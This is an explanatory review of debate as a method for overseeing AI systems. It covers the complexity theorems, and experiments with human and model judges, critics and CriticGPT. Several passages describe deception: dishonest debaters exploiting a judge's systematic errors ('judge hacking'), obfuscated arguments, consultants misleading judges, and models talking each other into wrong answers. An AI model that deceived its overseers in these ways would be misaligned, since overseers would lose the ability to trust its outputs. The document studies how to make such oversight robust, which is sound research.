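PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The computations can be very long, because a program can reuse its memory. A memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. For each problem, there is a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial-length debate in which the debater with the right answer wins if both play optimally. A judge working alone can decide only problems in P, and one who checks a single debater's evidence can decide those in NP.

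The ledger shows why the theorem holds. Take a program whose memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states. It either finishes within 2³⁰⁰ steps or returns to an earlier state and loops forever. Alice claims it ends with "yes" and writes down the contents of its memory at the halfway point. If she is wrong about the ending, either the program doesn't reach that halfway state from the start, or it doesn't get from there to "yes". Bob names the half he disputes, and Alice gives the memory state at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this, and after 300 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks against the program's rules.

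Debate with such a judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE either. A program can work out who would win by trying every possible debate one at a time, with only enough memory for the current one.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that the judge's limits need not be the bottleneck.

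Their one experiment used a small image classifier as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by the debaters. With six pixels, the judge was 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose them and 59.4% accurate when they were random. A later forum post, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added a baseline that pooled the judge's verdicts over many random selections of pixels, and debate barely beat it. The post's author suspects that the opponent mainly stopped the other debater from exploiting the judge's quirks, which is useful but is not the mechanism in the theorem.

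### Reading 23 bits out of a million

The halving debate saves the judge a lot of work, but the judge still has to follow it from round to round. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge needs to read. They count the bits that the judge inspects in the debaters' statements and the original question. The smallest number that always allows a correct verdict is the question's debate query complexity. This count doesn't include the length of the debate or the debaters' effort.

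Their basic result concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one, and any fixed computation on inputs of a given length can take this form. Suppose a circuit has 1,048,576 gates, or 2²⁰, and Alice claims that its output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate, which comes to more than a million bits. Bob then names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the following:

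- 20 bits of Bob's statement, which give the number of the gate
- 1 bit for the value Alice gave that gate
- 2 bits for the gate's inputs

That makes 23 bits. For a circuit with s gates, the bound is log₂(s) + 3, so doubling the circuit adds one bit. The verdict is reliable because if every gate's value follows from its inputs, the circuit's output must be right. If Alice's output is wrong, at least one gate is wrong and Bob can name it. If her record is honest, Bob has no wrong gate to name. In the ledger, Alice would write out all 1,023 sums at the start, and Bob would point to a single faulty sum or entry.

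Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply this to the judge. In an ordinary debate, the judge runs a polynomial-time program over everything the debaters wrote. For a question of n bits, that program amounts to a circuit with at most about nᶜ gates, where c is a fixed number. So Alice can write out the judge's calculation, Bob can name a gate in it, and the judge checks only that gate. The judge reads c × log(n) + 3 bits, which is O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log(n). If n is about a million and c is 3, the judge reads 63 bits.

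They prove that the questions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows the program a fixed hint for each question length. The judge can't manage with far fewer bits, because k yes-or-no readings can draw on at most 2ᵏ different positions, even if the judge uses each result to choose where to look next. An answer that depends on all of a million bits therefore requires at least 20 readings.

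Only the judge saves work, since Alice has to write out the whole computation. Bits are also a poor measure of a person's time. A person can check a gate in a moment, but an expert may need days to check a single claim about what an experiment shows.

### When the judge gets the step wrong

The theorems assume that the judge is right about the last step. In a favourable case, that step is a simple fact. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a large software change. One AI system defends the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a call the function makes to a shared library, and then to which version of that library is installed. The judge can look this up without understanding the rest of the code.

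Suppose the ledger's judge always misreads the 1 at the start of line 777 as a 7 but reads the other 1,023 lines correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%. If Alice makes the same claims as before, every false claim includes line 777, so an honest Bob must lead the judge to that line. The judge reads £741, and Alice wins. She will win the same way every time she adds £600 to the total.

A judge who misread one entry in a thousand at random would be much less of a problem, since neither Alice nor a model in training can exploit random errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe, therefore concentrates on systematic errors, but it leaves open how small those would have to be. People make many systematic errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic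 prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analysed this weakness in a 2026 paper on "judge hacking", in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise and partly test their work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Voudouris and his co-authors show that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. They argue that a judge has to be reliable in the worst case, over every claim that a debater could steer the argument towards, so average accuracy, such as the 99.9% in the ledger, is the wrong measure. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had suggested a similar measure, which rates a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is.

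As a remedy, Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider a jury of judges with different weaknesses. They predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias, and Carro and colleagues found this with a panel of copies of one model. Even different models may be too similar. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models voted on test questions, and the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

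A judge can also be too weak for debate to help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell with the idea that debate improves a judge's verdicts only above some minimum level of ability. Someone who can't add, for example, would not be helped by the ledger debate. Experiments with real judges are needed to find out whether people and models are above that level.

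### Judging a part without seeing the whole

Many questions can't be broken down into parts that a judge can settle by looking up the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that when people split a vague research question into parts, some of the parts are vague too. One example is how much evidence a particular experiment gives about whether an AI system is hiding its real aims. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake would undermine every conclusion based on the experiment. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of research on AI safety.

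Ought, a non-profit research lab, used the term "factored cognition" for dividing a complicated task among workers who each have very little context. In an experiment published in 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound.

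This exposed some of the false claims, because their arguments contained a step that looked implausible even on its own. But the participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle in that form, even for arguments with only a few steps.

Disagreement matters more when every step needs a verdict. Suppose each step has one reader, who is right 90% of the time independently of the others, and an argument passes only if every reader accepts it. A sound argument with five steps then passes 59% of the time, and one with 20 steps passes 12% of the time. In a debate the judge rules on only one step, so the errors don't compound, but the judge depends on an opponent to choose the right step.

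### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the first ledger dispute because he could add. In the PSPACE theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always tell which half is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what can happen when debaters can't tell, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose N is a 600-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the two primes, and neither debater can find them. Alice nevertheless claims that no whole number from 2 up to the square root of N divides N. She defends this as she defended the ledger, by splitting the range in half and claiming that neither half contains a divisor of N.

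Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor N to say which. He can only guess, and there are about a thousand halvings to come. Once he picks the wrong half, everything Alice still has to defend is true. The judge then tests a number that doesn't divide N, and Alice wins without needing to know where the flaw was.

In this example the judge could ignore the debate and run the quick test, but most arguments have no such test. The judge also can't rule against Alice whenever Bob insists that there is a flaw he can't locate, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any true argument. If N had been prime, an honest Alice would have argued in the same way. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that debate may never settle on the truth if misleading arguments are easy to make and look like legitimate long ones.

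The problem came to light in experiments described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, in which two human experts stood in for advanced AI systems and one of them defended a clearly worse answer. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They also looked for any strategy that would let the dishonest expert win reliably. Obfuscation emerged even though nobody had built it into the rules, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that training may drift towards it.

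Some errors are hard to locate even when nobody is hiding them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that exposing a wrong solution can require deriving the answer independently, which is much harder than spotting one faulty line.

### Debating the odds

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person can check. In the software example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this would mean complete documentation of how and why every piece of the code works, with an answer ready for any plausible objection. This gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

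Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, first appeared in 2025. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. Instead, he gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

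Suppose Alice divides the possible divisors of N into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob might give each range a 99% chance of containing none. His estimates still allow for one of the 100 ranges to contain a divisor, which would make Alice's original claim false. Alice can no longer win by being obscure, because she can't factor N either and so can't show which of Bob's estimates is wrong.

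Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. The argument about divisors is unstable even when N is prime, since lowering each of the 100 probabilities from 100% to 99% could overturn it. Bob would defeat this argument even though its conclusion is true, so the protocol rejects some true answers in order to keep out false ones.

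The guarantee is narrower than the PSPACE theorem in other ways. It applies only to questions where a true "yes" and a true "no" each have a proof that can be checked with the judge's help, and it assumes the judge's answers are correct. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error because that version defined stability by the probability of each part given the others instead of its probability alone. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

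*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question. Bob gives no probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or chooses a part of it to dispute. Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support some claim because 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error, and ten independent picks would find one about 94% of the time.

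If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false one would eliminate her majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol lets him reject the argument as too sensitive. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because an argument built on imprecise human judgments shouldn't depend on any one of them.

As the number of layers grows, Bob becomes less likely to reach a false item in one run, so the debate must be repeated more times to make up for this. If each paper's conclusion rests on a similar collection of evidence, and that evidence on another, his chance may fall to 1 in 64. Repeating the debate still takes far less work than checking all 970,299 items at the bottom. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol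 can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Further progress would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

Stable arguments usually need several independent pieces of evidence, and the judge may have no way to check that they are independent. For example, 66 papers that reuse one faulty survey look like 66 separate reasons. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, argues that a prover could supply correlated evidence that passes every check open to the judge and still removes the safety margin of a majority vote. The writer doesn't work on debate and posted the argument so that specialists could check it. But the inventors of prover-estimator debate acknowledge that their method for making arguments stable assumes independent evidence, and they list avoiding that assumption as an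 open problem.

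## Debates before judges who cannot solve the task themselves

To test debate with real judges, experimenters need questions with known answers and judges who can't find those answers alone. Early experiments withheld a text from the judges. Later ones showed judges the whole task but chose tasks too hard for them to solve. Debate gave clear gains in several of the hidden-text experiments, but its gains were less consistent when judges could see the whole task.

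### Judges who could not read the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, hired writers argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, and attached up to three short quotations to each argument. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

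The two sides in that experiment never answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments to see whether they would help, and gave 16 judges up to five minutes per decision. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments too. The differences were not statistically significant.

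In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge had to answer a question about a story without reading it. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Each could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the setup used for comparison, one person argued for a single answer, and that answer was wrong half the time.

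Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The researchers estimated the best achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or ambiguous. On average, debates revealed 3.5% of the story and consultancies 5.8%, so the judges' higher accuracy in debates did not come from reading more of the text.

Part of the judge's work in these debates, checking quotations, required only a comparison of strings of characters, which takes no understanding. Only the debaters had read the story, but the debating platform highlighted every passage that came from it word for word. The judge could therefore tell which quotations were genuine, and neither debater could pass off an invented one.

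A genuine quotation can be used to support a false conclusion. In one story that Parrish and colleagues used, an alien ship tells its passengers that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer cited the line to show that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed. The other cited it as a hint that the masters are bounty hunters, who would want their captives in good condition. The first writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. A judge who hasn't read the story can only wait to see whether the other writer quotes a passage that mentions them.

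Consultancy offers no such protection. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, and in 52% of the wrong verdicts the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In the debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim.

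When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. As a consultant, it was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Judges' accuracy in consultancies therefore depends on how well the consultant can deceive, and a model from 2023 is a weak test of that.

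Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then used stronger models as debaters and again hid the text from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates helped weaker model judges as well as people, and making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further. Some of the benefit may come just from hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained debaters, judges answered hard questions correctly 56.7% of the time after hearing one consultant, 62.0% after hearing two consultants who never answered each other, and 65.7% after a debate.

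### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to simulate debaters with superior ability, but it poorly matches the situation that worries AI developers, where an overseer may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow an advanced system's reasoning. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weak models judging strong ones.

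Debate's gains over consultancy shrank on tasks without a hidden text. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these tasks did not consistently beat asking the judge for its own answer, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In earlier experiments, quotations gave judges facts they could not otherwise get. A judge who already has the facts needs help with the reasoning, and must be able to tell whether that help is good.

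Elasky and colleagues investigated when that help works. In the earlier consultancies, experimenters had told the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time, which may make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. Elasky and colleagues instead had the producer write its own answer and argue for it. In a debate, the same model also played the critic, which was free to agree or disagree with the answer. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems, checked by hidden tests, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles.

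Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that accepts everything, so Elasky and colleagues used a score called macro-F1 instead. Let *a* be the number of right answers accepted, *b* wrong answers accepted, *c* right answers rejected and *d* wrong answers rejected. The score is the average of

2a / (2a + b + c) and 2d / (2d + b + c).

The checker in the worked example at the start accepted 665 of 700 right answers and 90 of 300 wrong ones. It scores 91% on acceptances and 77% on rejections, for an average of 84%. A checker that accepted all 1,000 answers would be right 70% of the time but would average only 41%.

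| Producer and critic | Judge | Task | Producer's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points, not significant |
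| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |

The judges' own solve rates do not explain which judges gained. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest solve rate and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B had the second highest and showed no measurable gain.

The table lists each kind of error Opus 4.5 made on the puzzles, as a share of all its verdicts, to show where the gains came from.

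| What the judge saw | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| The answer and the producer's defence | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| The answer and one critique | 0.8% | 19.2% |
| A full debate | 0.8% | 18.5% |

The producer's explanation helped the judge recognise right answers, but it also made wrong ones look right. Adding a critic removed much of that harm and kept the benefit, but the judge remained lenient. Given that about 39.5% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers it accepted works out to about 70% under consultancy, where there was no critic, and 47% after a debate. Gemini 3 Flash did better but still accepted about 22% of the wrong answers after a debate.

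### A critic worth hearing and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was with the answer alone. With gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with the smallest Qwen judge it was ahead by only 0.7 points, so neither judge could gain much from the critic. All five critics were better at checking answers than at solving the task, so that ability did not predict which pairs gained.

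The judges also differed in how often they checked the work themselves when they had a critic. Another model, Claude Opus, read samples of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code or working out the puzzle's rule. In the pairs that gained, the judge had checked in 78% to 100% of its correct verdicts, with or without a critic. Adding a critic lowered that share from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61–67% to 25–53% for the small Qwen judge. Elasky and colleagues describe these two judges as summarising the critic's testimony when they should have been verifying a claim.

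In one programming problem, the program has to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or report that this is impossible. A subtree consists of a node and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the submitted program reported only totals below three as impossible. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no mistake and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the lower limit was wrong. The judge then worked out the limit for itself, tried an impossible total that neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

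On another problem, the correct output for the input 0 was 1, but the submitted program printed 4. The critic named this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge then wrote a table of checks but did not actually check the program on this input. One line of the table listed a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain. The judge accepted the program and reported 99% confidence.

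A judge can also check an answer using only the producer's interpretation of the problem. On the puzzles, in 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the producer's rule and tested only what that rule suggested. In one puzzle, the producer claimed that a quarter of the finished grid was a copy of the input. Opus 4.5, as judge, confirmed this on the rows the producer had already discussed. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never tested the rule on that example.

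In the three pairs that gained, the judge did not need a full debate. Its score was statistically indistinguishable when it saw only the answer and the critic's first assessment, and its verdicts matched those after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Gemini pair, one critique cost about 13 cents a puzzle and a full debate about 49 cents. Two independent consultants, tested only on code, were no substitute for a critic, since they made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's.

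In the pairs that gained, the judge's score after hearing the critic came within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. The judge is useful when developers cannot trust the critic, but this experiment hardly tests that case because the critic had no incentive to mislead.

The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. When Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pair with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. This stronger judge scored higher than the original under consultancy but about the same after debate. A simpler prompt had the same effect on the original judge, cutting its gain to 7.3 points. With the longer prompt, which urged it to be sceptical and verify independently, the judge sometimes invented bugs. It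 rejected one correct program for a fault that the line before had ruled out. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate for this pair. However, another judge, gpt-oss-20B, did worse with the simpler prompt.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In the two pairings that showed no gain, the critic had no advantage and the judge also checked less, so the experiment can't show whether either problem alone would be enough to prevent a gain. Both problems may just be signs of weaker models. No person has yet checked Claude Opus's reviews of the transcripts, although a drop from 82% to 16% is hard to attribute to careless reviewing.

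The answer key used to score the judge also needs checking. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, debate seemed to raise the judge's false positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty problems and tests. One problem was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January the series should have ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's decision to accept them was scored as a mistake. A review of all 1,140 problems flagged at least one flaw in 57% of them.

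### Letting the experts agree

If weak judges often fail to check, a designer can ask less of them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the debate contest with a joint search for the truth. Two models that have given different answers look for the point that explains their disagreement, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. The judge sees the discussion and gives a verdict.

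The test used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Working alone, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered 19.6% correctly on average. After a debate they were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random. They were right 57.0% of the time after reading an independent case from each model, and 62.1% after the collaborative discussion.

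The judge contributed very little to that last figure. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always siding with the stronger model would have given 64.6%, though a user would need to know which model was stronger. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the method did badly on the hardest set of questions. The judges were right about 38% of the time after the discussion, compared with about 57% after reading independent cases, because the models had often persuaded each other to accept the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

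The method depends heavily on the assumption that the two models generally reason honestly, because the judge rejects almost nothing that they agree on. Its advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, who did about three points better with debate. A judge who can follow an argument learns something from the conflict between the models, which agreement hides.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

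The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* usually began with no strong opinion about the answers, because the questions were about fictional stories they didn't know. On 91% of the questions, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People who judge claims about the real world usually start with some belief, and if it is wrong, the debate has to change it.

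Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and printing human organs. They wrote pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to prefer the false statement.

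Participants first gave their general belief about the technology, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and chose again. In the supersonic debate, one side described Concorde's commercial service. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants were told not to look anything up, so they had to judge the two accounts by plausibility and memory.

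The study's main result comes from 92 of the 507 human judgments it collected in five experiments. Before the debate, 41.3% of these judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did (p = 0.028). Nineteen changed from the false statement to the true one, and four changed the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, 16 changed to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

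The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate does. The group with that gain started below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. Two other groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them. One went from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The three gains average about ten points. With samples of this size, chance could also explain the gap between the final scores after debate (57.6%) and consultancy (48.8%). The direction in which people changed their minds is stronger evidence.

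Debate helped most where the judge's starting belief was wrong. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with a mistaken general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a correct one. Most of the mistaken group still chose the false statement after the debate. In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues (2025) sorted judges by their beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues report that people gained less in that study.

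### Why people gained and weaker models did not

Carro and colleagues had models that rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks judge the same debates. These judges gave the following results when they were not assigned a belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
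| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

These model judges are weaker than the debaters but know far more than the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by six points, but it was still right much more often than people were after their gain. The comparison between people and models measures improvement, and a judge that starts at 85% or 93% has little room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The facts about Concorde were probably in the models' training data, while many participants first learned them in the debate. This would also explain why the model judges of Khan and colleagues improved, since they could not have known what was in the hidden text.

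Gemma-3-4B had plenty of room to improve but fell to about the level of guessing, so lack of room can't explain its result. A judge this small may be unable to tell a sound argument from a fluent one, so a well-argued falsehood leads it to miss questions it would otherwise have got right. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found that debate worked best when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not far weaker. Human judges are hard to place on this scale because they know less than these models about most subjects but may be better at noticing when an argument is incoherent. Carro and colleagues did not directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters, and they suggest only tentatively that it matters.

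To make the models more like the human participants, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not significantly change that of the other three commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false, as if it had used the debate to support the position it already held. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to abandon that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

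The two main studies are also hard to combine. Elasky and colleagues used problems that a judge can check by calculation and critics who were free to agree, while Carro and colleagues used facts that the judge could not check and debaters who had to defend a fixed statement. Nobody has tested human judges on the programming debates, so it is unclear whether the judges or the tasks explain the difference. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside expert verified them. Because the false statements were fixed in advance, a debater could not look for the claim that a particular judge was most likely to get wrong.

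### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested the proposal to replace the single judge with a jury. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote as its verdict. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant.

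Arithmetic explains part of this. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 65% at p = 0.6 and 35% at p = 0.4. Voting therefore adds a few points once the debate has brought individual judges above 50%, but lowers accuracy if they are still below. Judges' confidence was also somewhat informative. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate, 74% were right.

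Talking after reading the debate did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before conversations of three to ten minutes and 62.2% afterward.

Panels of models did worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give way, whichever side was right. In discussions that did not require a consensus, 25.8% of judges who were alone in being right abandoned their answer, compared with 17.7% of those who were alone in being wrong.

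Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels, which had seven judges drawn from five different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. For panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Carro and colleagues had also given the mixed judges different ages, backgrounds and other personal details to act out, so those roles, as well as the variety of models, may have contributed to the improvement.

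## Non-experts given critiques or a fact-checking procedure

Besides debates, which give the judge two opposing cases, researchers have tried simpler kinds of help for people who can't judge an answer alone. These include critiques written by a model and procedures, such as a set of things to look up before deciding. Critiques have helped people find more real flaws. Procedures have been less successful, partly because people tend to defer to the model they are supposed to be checking.

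### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One story praises a quiet, hard-working king and ends by calling him "Minecraft Steve". The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it is a video game.

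The researchers asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some reviewers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. To test whether the critiques led to better criticism and not just more of it, the researchers also had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so reviewers with help were not accepting critiques indiscriminately.

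Even with help, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time. A model may also recognise that a summary is flawed without being able to describe the flaw, so a reviewer who relies on its critiques would not learn of it. Saunders and colleagues compared these two abilities and found no clear sign that the gap between them was narrowing in larger models.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer programs rather than summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and used ratings of critiques of that code to train a critic called CriticGPT. In one example, a program should open files only inside a folder called /safedir. The program checks whether the file's address starts with those characters, and CriticGPT flagged this check because a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir2,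 would also pass.

The human reviewers in this study typically had five years of experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues noticed that people wrote fewer comments without help and sometimes didn't know the software library that a program used.

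The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. A longer list of reported problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff but did not know which setting would be best for training.

When reviewers started from CriticGPT's list, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. The reviewers therefore contributed mainly by removing false complaints, which is easier than finding bugs.

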